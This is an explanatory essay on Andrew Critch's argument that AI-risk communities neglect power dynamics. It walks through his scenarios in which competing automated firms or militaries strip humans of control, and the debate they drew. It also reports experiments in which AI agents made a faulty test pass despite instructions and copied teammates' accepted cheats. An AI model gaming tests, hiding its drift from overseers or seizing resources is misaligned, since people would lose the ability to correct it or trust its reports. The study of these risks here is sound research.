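# Andrew Critch's argument that AI risk thinkers neglect power dynamics

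## The 2021 post and the idea of many people delegating to many AI systems

Andrew Critch is a mathematician and AI researcher who studies the risks that advanced AI poses to whole societies. On 1 June 2021 he published an essay on the web forum LessWrong, *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot in our collective world-modeling*. He argued that two communities that had worried about AI earlier than most were missing a large part of the problem, which he called "power dynamics". He used the term broadly to cover how people, companies and states gain influence, use it, and bargain and fight over it, including what happens once they all have powerful AI systems.

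The rationality community consists of the people and organisations around LessWrong, who try to improve human reasoning. Its best-known writer on AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, as *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts. The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. For many members, these include reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe.

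Critch wrote as an insider. He says on his website that he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on decision-making, while finishing a mathematics doctorate at Berkeley. He then worked as an algorithmic stock trader in New York, was a research fellow at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, and joined Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2017. He now runs a company, Encultured AI, and works about a day a week at the Berkeley centre. So the "our" in the essay's title includes him, and he admitted that he too had sometimes avoided the subject.

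### The thesis and its three premises

The essay grew out of a series of private conversations. Critch had been urging more attention to "multi/multi" dynamics, his shorthand for situations in which many human stakeholders use many AI systems. He found LessWrong's readers harder to persuade than morally minded AI researchers with no close tie to either community. Some of the readers told him that the two communities reason unusually carefully, so a topic that gets little interest from them probably doesn't matter, and the researchers who do care about it have probably picked up a bias from their institutions.

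Critch thought these readers were sincere and proposed the opposite explanation, that the communities had become "systematically biased to ignore multi/multi dynamics, and power dynamics more generally". He labeled each part of the essay by how well supported it was, from "publicly verifiable facts" down to "speculation", and in the conclusion he only asked readers to consider that a filter bubble may have formed. He also thought the technical side of the blind spot might be shrinking since *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* was published, a 2020 research agenda by Allan Dafoe and colleagues.

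The argument comes apart into three premises:

1. Multi/multi dynamics bear on whether humanity survives advanced AI.
2. The rationality and EA communities neglect them.
3. Bias, and not good judgement, explains the neglect.

Most of the essay is about the claim of bias, which is easy to read too much into. Suppose, with invented numbers, that careful thinkers pass over an unimportant topic 90% of the time and an important one 10% of the time. Their silence then multiplies the odds that the topic is unimportant by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If a bias instead makes them pass over this topic 90% of the time whether or not it matters, the multiplier is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so their silence doesn't change the odds.

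By showing that people are biased against the topic, Critch can at most remove a reason for dismissing it. He can't show that it deserves attention, because people can also be biased against subjects that don't. He needs a separate argument that multi/multi dynamics matter for survival, and he pointed readers to his earlier posts and a long report he had written the year before.

### Delegation, from one of each to many of each

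Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how 29 technical research directions bear on human extinction. They left lesser catastrophes aside because survival is a concrete goal that almost everyone shares. Throughout, they describe the relation between people and AI as delegation, in which humans hand a task to one or more AI systems. They chose the word so that no argument would depend on an AI system having its own point of view.

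Delegation comes in four cases, each named by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, a woman might ask one AI assistant to buy her a concert ticket for under £60. Any failure involves only the two of them, and might happen because the assistant misunderstood her or because she couldn't stop it in time. In single/multi delegation, she uses one system to search for tickets, another to manage her budget and a third to manage her calendar. Each may do its own job well while together they buy a ticket for a night when she is away.

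In multi/single delegation, she and her friends share one assistant and disagree about the price and the date. Even if the assistant is perfectly obedient, someone has to decide whom it should obey. In multi/multi delegation, forty thousand fans each send an assistant to the same sale in the same second. Prices jump and the website fails, even though every assistant did what its owner asked.

Single/single alignment is researchers' term for getting one AI system to do what its one user or owner wants. Everybody in the ticket sale had an AI system aligned in this way, but it didn't help.

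The cases are less distinct than their labels suggest. A "single human stakeholder" can be an institution if it is united enough that an AI system could treat it as one person, though Critch and Krueger leave open when a real institution is that united. Several interacting systems can also count as one composite system, and they think both descriptions are sometimes useful.

### Why one system would not stay one system

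Critch and Krueger observed that by 2020, most technical work on catastrophic risk from AI dealt with single/single delegation. They found this focus understandable, because single/single delegation is the simplest case and making an AI system do what even one person wants remains hard in many domains. But they argued that the simplest case would not last. According to what they call the multiplicity thesis, once someone can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, there will probably soon be incentives for other people to acquire a share of control over it, or for its creators or others to reproduce it.

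They describe four pathways. Outsiders will want to own the system or share control of it because it can have so much effect. The creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they never expected to succeed and so never settled the question beforehand, which would split one stakeholder into several. Both pathways increase the number of people involved. The number of systems grows when the creators sell copies, which they have an economic reason to do, and when rival research groups see what the system can do and build their own.

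Selling and copying are ordinary practices for technology companies, so these pathways require few assumptions. But the thesis is about incentives, which other factors can outweigh. Creators might keep a system to themselves, or the first system might grow so powerful that no rival catches up. One commenter on the 2021 essay argued that the outcome still depends on whether the first project to reach superhuman AI is safe. Another noted that many in the two communities held technical beliefs implying an unusually "unipolar" world, with one dominant AI-enabled power, in the period that matters most, though the commenter mostly disagreed with those beliefs.

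Much of the disagreement about the first premise is over whether the first powerful system will decide everything. If it does, then aligning that system is most of the problem, and multi/multi delegation hardly arises. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, a forum post from November 2020, Critch expected powerful AI to spread fairly widely once developers could align it with individual users. He allowed that he might be wrong, and welcomed research on the case where it does not spread.

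### Whether to prepare in advance

Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view on which nobody needs to work on the consequences of delegation now, even if many people will end up delegating to many AI systems. The view concerns AI that is close to being "prepotent", their word for technology that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and that no group of humans could stop. On this view, people who held such systems would coordinate by ordinary, non-technical means, as people have before. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which bans the production of CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered that these chemicals damage the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy, governs the basic protocols of the internet by "rough consensus and running code".

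The pessimistic view has its own precedents. On 6 May 2010, the trading algorithms of competing firms interacted to produce the "flash crash" in financial markets. In the First World War, generals used outdated tactics against machine guns and mustard gas, and casualties were unprecedented. Critch and Krueger also imagine that ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might advance rapidly. But before anyone had worked out rules for the new conditions, the change might mostly speed up polluting industries or set off a scramble for political and economic power. They suspect that a sudden spread of well-aligned AI systems could destabilize the world in a similar way.

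A few analogies can't settle a forecast, and either side could find more. But these differ in two ways that matter for AI. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol had years to confer, while the trading firms of May 2010 had no time. The parties in the optimistic examples also wanted roughly the same thing, an intact ozone layer or a network that works, while the armies of 1914 did not.

Critch and Krueger decline to choose between the two views. "In place of a prediction", they offer the value judgement that it is wise to think in technical detail about the challenges of multi/multi delegation, and possible solutions, before the world becomes unstable enough to need those solutions. They call this multi/multi preparedness. Their reason is that the most useful pessimism "renders its own predictions invalid by preventing them".

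This argument is hard to reject, partly because accepting it commits people to so little. It holds even if the optimists turn out to be right, just as a fire drill is sensible in a building that never burns. But it doesn't specify how much effort to move, or from where, and Critch and Krueger say they do not rank their 29 directions. A researcher could accept all of it and carry on with single/single alignment, as one commenter did in 2021, granting that power dynamics are important but leaving them to other people.

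### Putting numbers on it

In the November 2020 post, Critch scored ten existing research areas by how much contributions to them would help "existential safety", by which he meant preventing AI from posing risks at least as morally significant as human extinction. He called the scores "entirely subjective". "Zero" in the third column means that the area, in its simplest form, involves no human stakeholder.

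| Research area | What it studies | Simplest case | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | keeping systems reliable when conditions change | zero/single | 1/10 |
| Agent foundations | the basic theory of agents and decisions | zero/single | 3/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | training several agents that interact | zero/multi | 2/10 |
| Preference learning | inferring what people want | single/single | 1/10 |
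| Side-effect minimisation | avoiding unintended harm during a task | single/single | 4/10 |
| Human-robot interaction | how people and machines work together | single/single | 6/10 |
| Interpretability | making a system's reasoning intelligible | single/single | 8/10 |
| Fairness | making automated decisions fair | multi/single | 6/10 |
| Computational social choice | algorithms for group decisions | multi/single | 7/10 |
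| Accountability | holding people and institutions to account for what AI systems do | multi/multi | 8/10 |

The three areas with several human stakeholders have an average score of 7. The other seven average about 3.6, though they include interpretability, which ties for the top score. Critch favored work that helps society govern AI, rather than work that simply involves many AI systems. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning only 2 because he feared it would mostly help companies deploy fleets of fast-moving machines. Interpretability scored well largely because, without it, institutions that rely heavily on AI could become opaque to one another and so find it harder to cooperate.

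Critch thinks technical research affects politics because governments rarely require what companies can plausibly call impossible. A company can dismiss a public demand as unreasonable if the algorithms needed to meet it are ten years of research away, but this is harder once the algorithms exist. Critch therefore wanted computer scientists to anticipate the demands of the next 10 to 30 years and start working early on ways to meet them.

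Critch gave agent foundations, a speciality of MIRI, 8/10 for educational value, the highest of the ten, but a low score for helpfulness. To illustrate its importance, he supposed that people perform an AI-related operation a million times and that each instance is safe with probability *p*. All of them are then safe with probability *p* to the power of 1,000,000, so *p* must be about 99.99994% to reach even 55%. He scored the field low for helpfulness because a deep understanding of how agents decide could equally serve an advertiser trying to control public opinion.

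Critch had a low opinion of robustness research because he thought companies would pay for it anyway, since they cannot sell unreliable products, and that progress on it would mainly bring the release date forward. He extended the point to alignment, arguing that better alignment would put powerful systems into use sooner and leave society less time to negotiate treaties about them. He compared his unease to what he felt in 2011, when he became convinced that deep learning would take off and create a need for alignment work that few researchers then took seriously.

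A commenter objected that developers weigh several qualities at once. If they release a system when its reliability and speed together pass some threshold, research on reliability does make systems more reliable at release. Critch answered that reliability dominates such decisions so strongly that he could treat it as the only factor. Neither offered data. If the commenter was right, the 1/10 for robustness is too low, and the case for moving researchers out of alignment is weaker.

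The same commenter asked whether AI systems that represent their users well could also look after those users' interests in society at large. Critch replied that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual agency does not by itself make a society better at surviving, and might hasten its destruction. He explained how in a March 2021 follow-up about what he called robust agent-agnostic processes, which continue regardless of which agent performs each step. He said that unsafe processes of this type accounted for most of the probability he then gave to human extinction from transformative advances in AI.

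## How competition could remove human control with no single actor to blame

Critch's example of a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler tries to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the people in front choose the way, but different people may be in front at different times. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), he argued that some RAAPs could end in human extinction.

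It may be easier to keep one walker away from the restaurant by changing the whole group's plan than by persuading that person to leave the others. Similarly, Critch thought aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would not stop some dangerous processes, and might even be harder than changing how all the companies interact.

### The Production Web

His main story, the Production Web, begins with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build "management assistants", software that analyzes a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that the software can direct their staff with almost no help, and can even resolve conflicts. Companies that don't automate fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry.

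The most automated companies close deals fastest, and they increasingly deal with one another. Companies in materials, construction, real estate and utilities eventually form a web with robotic factories that can build almost anything. This web needs no input from companies outside it. One company in the web develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced their human workers with robots and software and given the workers very generous retirement packages.

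Human-run banks are now too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail needed for an audit. Legal action is also difficult, because antitrust cases depend on showing harm to consumers and the companies sell people many goods at very low prices. Even the boards can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or appeasing it. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, the factories are too well defended, and too many people depend on them, for anyone to shut them down. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

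Critch wrote three versions of this slow story. In version 1a, software replaces managers first and engineers later. Version 1b reverses the order. In version 1c, banks automate and keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. But some countries loosen their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. All three versions end in extinction, as does a much faster fourth one, in which automated organizations broker deals in a new digital currency.

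Critch attributes the common ending to a control loop. In his account, competitive pressure corrects deviations much as a thermostat holds a room at 20°C whether the cold comes in through a door or a window. A company or country that is slow at a task loses business to a faster one, so somebody eventually automates each slow step, and the slow steps are the human ones. The common ending illustrates the concept, but it isn't evidence that the real loop is so strong, since Critch wrote every version to end that way.

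In Flash War, a faster story, two countries build AI systems to monitor each other's weapons and threaten total retaliation against any attack. One system malfunctions, and the war that follows kills everyone, whether the countries automated the decision to retaliate or left it to human officers.

When LessWrong's users later reviewed posts from 2021, two of them disagreed about the RAAP post. One ranked it among "the most important ever written" on AI doom, because it shows that a catastrophe doesn't require one agent to take over the world. This reviewer had made everyone they mentored study it, but doubted its assumption that companies always make the most efficient change, since large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel. The other reviewer thought the post was well written but a distraction, because the biggest problems come from AI systems acting as agents.

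### Whether loyal AI systems would let it happen

The skeptical reviewer pointed to earlier comments by the AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano. Kosoy had objected that the management assistants plainly do not serve their owners, which is an ordinary failure of single/single alignment. She accepted that AI systems loyal to different people might still interact badly, but argued that people who had a loyal system could have it design systems that cooperate.

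Christiano asked why the shareholders get so little. He argued that an aligned company would also automate fully, join the same trading network and produce at close to maximum efficiency. Competition therefore explains why the companies in the story produce so much, but not why they stop passing the proceeds to their owners. If the system were heading for disaster, an aligned AI chief executive would warn the board. If oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure oxygen for people as the machines in the story work to supply factories with electricity.

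Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, extended the argument to governments. He noted that the United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined GDP of over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. A few governments could therefore force a slowdown and still stay ahead of smaller powers. Loyal AI advisers would warn leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill everyone, including the leaders themselves. Shulman expected the leaders to respond as they have to the threat of nuclear war, not as they have to climate change. He thought reasonably effective single/single alignment would eliminate "a supermajority of the risk".

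One commenter described a Flash War in which the AI systems are loyal but bad at bargaining. They recommend hair-trigger threats in good faith, and leaders who have seen them excel at other tasks take the advice. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems, since an AI powerful enough to be trusted with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast the danger. The commenter's scenario is possible, but it requires AI systems to be much worse at bargaining than at the tasks that earned them leaders' trust, and nobody in the exchange showed that this was likely.

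Critch himself answered that his critics treated alignment as all or nothing, when real systems will only be more or less aligned. Another commenter illustrated this with AI systems whose goals are 90% human values and 10% control of resources. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 such systems share a world where human values are fulfilled at a level of 100. Each system can take 10 units of resources, which lowers that level by 1. By its own goals, it gains 0.1 × 10 = 1 and loses 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it takes the resources. Once all 100 have done so, the level is 0, and each system scores 1 instead of the 90 it would have scored if none had.

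No system did more than a hundredth of the damage, and all of them would have been better off with a deal. This is a bargaining failure, an outcome that all parties dislike and could have avoided by making an agreement. Critch said he should have used the term more often in his stories. But systems that lose 89 points without an agreement have a strong reason to look for one, and the commenter who proposed the formula thought that bad bargainers would also be bad at acquiring resources.

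Christiano pressed Critch to say what an aligned AI chief executive would decide as things went wrong. In Critch's account, it meets the board regularly at first, which keeps its decisions close to what the board wants. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to hold fewer. It may warn that its decisions will then suit the board less well, and the board answers that "done is better than perfect". Every board wishes the others would stop, but they can't make a deal, partly because of antitrust law.

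Christiano called a system that keeps its owner happy at each decision, while drifting away from what the owner really wants, "a paradigm example of being misaligned". The dispute is partly about words, but a commenter suggested that it also involves a factual question about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team can check a system in a couple of days, a board that skips the check is giving in to competitive pressure, as Critch says. If checking takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, the board lacks a workable method of alignment in the first place.

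The *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of research in the field, concluded that the story would stop being plausible if either failure became much less severe. Critch agreed, so the remaining disagreement was mainly about which failure an additional researcher should work on.

### What it costs to keep humans in charge

Critch also argued that the pursuit of power could spread from one society to another. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts efficiency first develops within A, and its fully automated companies make A more productive. B feels threatened and lets a similar subculture grow. Each step is too small to make the leaders negotiate, and by the time the danger is obvious, they have little power left to act. The AI systems serve their owners, but those owners don't care about preserving humanity.

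Christiano asked why the power-seekers would win, since people who care about human welfare can invest too. He estimated that if the average person saves 99% of their income and one person saves only 95%, the share of the world's wealth held by the person who saves 95% will fall by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

Even this looks too pessimistic. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to saving, and everybody else saves 99% of their income and becomes 10,000 times richer, someone who saves 95% still becomes about 6,900 times richer. They spend five times as much of their income as everybody else and keep about 69% of their original share of wealth (10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69).

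Christiano's example answers the claim that people who only want to accumulate wealth would crowd out everyone else just by saving more, but it doesn't answer Critch's worry about speed. Critch already agreed that supporting humans takes few resources in the long run. But a company that has stopped consulting its board may grow faster on the same investment, and the difference compounds. If consulting the board halved a company's growth rate, the company would grow only 100-fold while the economy grew 10,000-fold, so its share would fall to a hundredth of what it was. In Christiano's example, the penalty is only about 4%. Christiano thought the real penalty was extremely small, while Critch thought the difficulty of coordinating would make it large. Neither had measured it.

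Wealth may also be the wrong measure, because owning 6,900 times as much does not help if factories have used up the oxygen. Christiano thought competition would most obviously do harm through war or insecure property rights, and he wanted more discussion of treaties that could prevent this.

He also doubted that the power-seeking parts of rival societies would cooperate better than the societies themselves, because an American widget maker that gave its methods to Chinese firms would lose out to one that sold them. Critch replied that highly automated firms would be good at finding bargains that benefit both sides, such as two monopolies agreeing to charge each other less. Even if so, loyal AI systems could presumably find such bargains for their owners too.

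### Critch's odds and a later version of the story

In the same exchange, Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would keep loosening their control over AI this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world. He wrote that both figures were well below his estimates from three years earlier because computer scientists had begun to discuss negative outcomes more openly and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

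Critch soon became far more pessimistic. In *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023), he put the chance of extinction from interactions among individually obedient AI systems at about 50%, and from a single out-of-control system at 15–25%. He gave humanity around a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years. In October 2024, in a post about his reasons for working in health technology, he gave 35% to losing control of one of the first systems with human-level general abilities and a further 50% to a gradual loss of control afterwards, which left a 15% chance of survival. These are one experienced person's judgements, and his figure for gradual extinction rose from "at least 10%" to about 50% in two years.

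The 2024 post also changed the mechanism, which Critch called "industrial dehumanization". Automation spreads through mining, construction, manufacturing and freight until machines can sustain an economy without people. Meanwhile, healthcare, farming and other industries that serve only humans decline. He expected this to happen because 1–10% of people would tolerate it, and some would welcome it. He called this attitude "successionism". Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, he thought more than 1% of AI developers held it, and perhaps as many as 10%. He proposed building up the industries that serve humans so that they have the money and political influence to defend human interests.

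This version avoids Christiano's objection, because the AI systems may obey their owners perfectly. But it gives up part of the original idea, since there are now people to blame, and it needs an explanation of how so small a minority would prevail. One commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold a large majority of economic and political power. The commenter expected the harder task to be getting them to agree that the danger was real and to agree on a response.

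### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence without any AI system turning on its owner. They start from the fact that economies, states and cultures have always depended on human work and thought, which gives people influence over them. That dependence fades as AI becomes a more competitive alternative to human workers, decision-makers, artists and even companions. A government funded by automated industry, for example, has less need to keep its citizens healthy or content. David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, is a co-author of the paper.

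One of the co-authors connected this to alignment in a forum discussion. Institutions such as companies and governments, not individuals, build and run most AI systems. If AI systems are loyal to these institutions, and the institutions serve people less than they seem to, then people can lose their influence even if alignment succeeds. Christiano had asked why a company would stop serving its shareholders. On this account, a company can keep serving them while everyone whose influence came from being needed loses it.

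The forum post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that handing decisions to aligned AI could be a very good outcome, because humans are often selfish and incompetent, and better decisions might give them more effective control over their situation. It also argues that people could deal with gradual problems as they emerge, but might notice an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup too late to respond.

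The argument about timing is harder to answer, because a slow process gives many warnings. But warnings help only if the people who notice them can still act, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the means to do so. In a related discussion, a commenter asked who would be seeking a wise AI's advice. The commenter imagined the AI replying that the government needed massive reform, but that the law forbade it to explain how to destabilize a government.

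*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. Shulman argued, in effect, that governments would interrupt it. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* accepted the problem but denied that it was existential by itself. The commenter reasoned that humanity's potential would technically be fulfilled even if a billionaire took over the Earth and killed almost everyone except his ideological allies.

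### Agents that behave worse together

Most of this debate has relied on stories and invented numbers, but experiments can test one assumption behind it, that an AI system which behaves well alone will also behave well in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, most of them using a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy the test and required the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

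Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, they could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each labeled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced cheating but didn't stop it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

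Vaid also planted one persistent cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On one problem, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On a second problem nobody cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

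The warnings in the team experiments are relevant to Christiano's expectation that an aligned system would speak up. After an honest teammate's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat carried no label, but 82% did if the file showed that it had been accepted. These warnings went to other AI agents, however, not to a human owner who could stop the cheating agents.

One result supports Critch's critics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, training individual systems better would also protect the group.

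The experiments did not test economic competition, since the agents had no customers to lose and no board telling them to hurry. They copied a cheat because they saw it, and often because the system had approved it, whereas the companies in the Production Web automate because they would otherwise go out of business. To test Critch's control loop, an experimenter would have to put cautious agents at a competitive disadvantage and see whether they survive.

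## Whether the communities neglect power, and compared with whom

Critch's second premise is that the rationality and EA communities neglect multi/multi dynamics, and power more generally. In a comment on the 2021 essay, Paul Christiano objected that it merged two activities, and that the communities neglect only one of them. The first, which he called X, is thinking about how conflict works and how it affects people's ability to achieve things they all want. The second, Y, is thinking about how actions shift the balance of power and how one should try to shift it. Both include setting priorities based on that thinking.

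Suppose two AI companies are racing. A researcher who models the race to find out when both will cut corners on safety is doing X. A donor who backs the more careful company so that it wins is doing Y. A diplomat who drafts a treaty to slow both is mostly doing X, because both may prefer a limit to a race. But a limit can also protect the leader's advantage, so the company in second place might reasonably call the treaty Y.

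Christiano thought the communities did a lot of X and traditionally avoided Y. He avoided Y deliberately because he preferred to look for outcomes that benefit everyone, and especially to prevent catastrophes in which nobody gets what they want. Outside the communities, he wrote, social pressure pushes conversations about alignment toward arguments about who should have power, and in his experience Y derails them perhaps ten times as often as X. He feared that lumping X and Y together would make it harder to defend alignment as a separate project.

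### A rough count

Christiano estimated that under 2% of the work at NeurIPS 2020, a leading machine-learning conference, concerned scenarios with several AI systems, compared with 10–20% in the EA and rationality communities. For the communities, he counted topics such as game theory among AI systems, alignment schemes with several users, and designs that reduce the risk of bargaining failure.

These figures are Christiano's impressions, and he didn't publish a count. He wrote that he was unsure of the communities' figure, though anything below 10% would have surprised him. NeurIPS also covers all of machine learning, including many papers unrelated to the future of society. People who think about that future for a living may simply be more likely to imagine a world with several AI systems.

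A small community can devote a large share of its people to studying power and still do very little work on it. To use invented numbers, 2% of 10,000 machine-learning researchers is 200 people, while 15% of a community of 400 is 60. But Critch's premise is about how the communities direct their attention, so the share is the right measure.

One commenter searched LessWrong for "confidence building measures", which are steps that rivals take to reassure each other before a crisis, such as the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. Of the five mentions found, two were the commenter's own, two were incidental, and only one, a summary of a paper on military AI, discussed the idea properly. A single search is weak evidence, because people can discuss an idea under another name. Still, confidence-building measures are a central topic in power dynamics, and five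 mentions is not many for a community that supposedly discusses power dynamics a lot.

### Critch changes the comparison

Critch agreed that the communities think more about these problems than the average AI researcher does, but said his argument didn't depend on that comparison. His concern was that they fall short of "the forces that will actually shape the future", which he thought were driven mainly by the people most skilled at shifting the balance of power. By that standard he thought the communities were weak at both X and Y, and he added that they mostly regard such people's skills with disdain. He exempted Christiano from this complaint, which was about the average LessWrong reader or the average AI researcher interested in alignment.

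The essay had instead claimed that morally minded AI researchers were easier to persuade than LessWrong's readers. That can be true even if Christiano's numbers are right, because a group that spends little time on a topic may still be open to it.

Critch also preferred to divide the subject into three activities: understanding how power dynamics play out, working out which actions are best given that understanding, and taking them. In the race between two companies, someone might predict that the company that is behind will skip safety tests, conclude that a joint testing agreement would help most, and lobby both companies to sign one. A person can be good at one of these activities and bad at another. Critch thought the communities had weaknesses in all three, and was more confident of this than of any explanation for it.

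The new comparison makes his claim much harder to test. Anyone can count conference papers, but ministers and chief executives rarely publish their reasoning about power. Their success is a poor guide to their skill, since a mediocre strategist with a large army can beat a brilliant one with a small army. The comparison is also lopsided, because the average member of almost any group, probably including a political science department, would look weak beside the most skilled power brokers alive.

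Critch's standard has a rationale, because a company that is losing to its competitors gains little from being better run than the average company. But people can work hard at something and still fall short of the best, so falling short isn't evidence of neglect. A better test, which neither Critch nor Christiano proposed, would be to have both groups forecast the same events, such as whether two governments will sign a treaty or which faction will win control of a company.

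### Whether to call it bargaining

Another commenter thought Critch's argument was decent but that the phrase "power dynamics" would rightly put readers off, and suggested "bargaining dynamics" instead. The commenter saw "power" as like a statistical summary, which may correlate with who gets their way but doesn't explain how they get it. In the commenter's view, a better model would start from what each actor can do and use game theory to work out how they will interact.

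A second commenter replied that power is partly recursive, which such models leave out. A has power if B will do what A wants, but B's willingness depends on A's power. Everybody watches everybody else and adjusts, so a belief can set events in motion, "like a rumor starting a stampede".

Suppose ten officers are considering a coup, and each will join only if at least six others do. If they all expect one another to join, they all do and overthrow the president's government, but if they all expect one another to stay out, none of them join. The officers command the same soldiers and weapons in both cases, so an analyst who knew only their capabilities couldn't tell whether the president was powerful.

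Game theory can describe this situation, and another reply recommended the work of Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied threats and coordination. But both outcomes in the example are consistent with the theory. To predict which will happen, the analyst has to find out what the officers believe about one another, which takes the kind of knowledge a politician or spy might have.

The choice of name also affects Critch's premise. "Bargaining" describes X well but Y badly. If Critch had claimed only that the communities neglect bargaining, his claim would have been easier to check, and probably false when the communities are compared with other AI researchers.

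### What researchers feared and what they studied

A survey from the same period helps distinguish what researchers believed from what they worked on. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021) asked 135 AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of several scenarios, and 75 replied.

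In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single hostile AI system quickly takes over the world. Two other scenarios came from Christiano's writing. In one, several AI systems seek influence until humans lose theirs, and in the other, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war made worse by AI. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%.

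The median researcher therefore considered war about as likely as a single hostile system. But Clarke and colleagues observed that the single-system scenario had "received far more scrutiny than the others", most of which had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. This supports a narrower version of Critch's premise, that researchers took conflict seriously but had studied it less than their own probabilities would suggest. However, their median confidence in those probabilities was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and every scenario received a probability of 70% or more from at least one respondent. The sample also included governance specialists, who presumably think about power more than the average LessWrong reader.

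Even a reliable probability wouldn't show how much work each scenario deserves. A reader, Maxime Riche, used the survey results to estimate that improving cooperation was about half as important as solving the hardest form of the alignment problem. Sam Clarke doubted that the survey could support this, partly because some kinds of cooperation would make both war and misaligned AI less likely.

### How many people work on it

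Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates the number of full-time staff working on many of the field's research agendas. It lists six agendas under "Multi-agent first", a heading added that year.

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time staff | Funders include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning to context | fitting AI into good human practices and institutions | 5 | ARIA, OpenAI |
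| Aligning to the social contract | basing AI's values on civic principles | 5–10 | Google DeepMind, Macroscopic Ventures |
| Theory for aligning multiple AIs | predicting how AI systems will interact | 10 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Tools for aligning multiple AIs | testing and auditing groups of AI systems | 10–15 | Coefficient Giving, Cooperative AI Foundation |
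| Aligned to who? | respecting the values of many people and cultures | 5–15 | Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind |
| Aligning what? | treating institutions, markets and cultures as things to align | 5–10 | Future of Life Institute, Emmett Shear |

The estimates add up to 40–65 people, while Arb Research estimates that more than 500 work on "iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behavior by training it on its outputs. The 40–65 total may be too high. *Methodology*, the reviewers' description of how they worked, explains that the same people can appear under several agendas, and Critch appears under three of these six. Only the two agendas on "multiple AIs", with 20–25 people, are mainly about how AI systems interact.

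The gap doesn't show that the communities neglect the subject, though. Post-training teams at most of the large AI companies do iterative alignment, and many of those companies' employees may have no connection to EA or LessWrong. Some other agendas are even smaller. "Scientist AI", an attempt to build useful AI that doesn't act on its own, has 1–10 people. The review also leaves out policy and strategy, where much of the work on power probably is, and it doesn't collect funding amounts.

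The *Shallow review*'s figures are also rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, and a commenter found invented titles in another section. But the figures are unlikely to be wrong by enough to close a gap this large.

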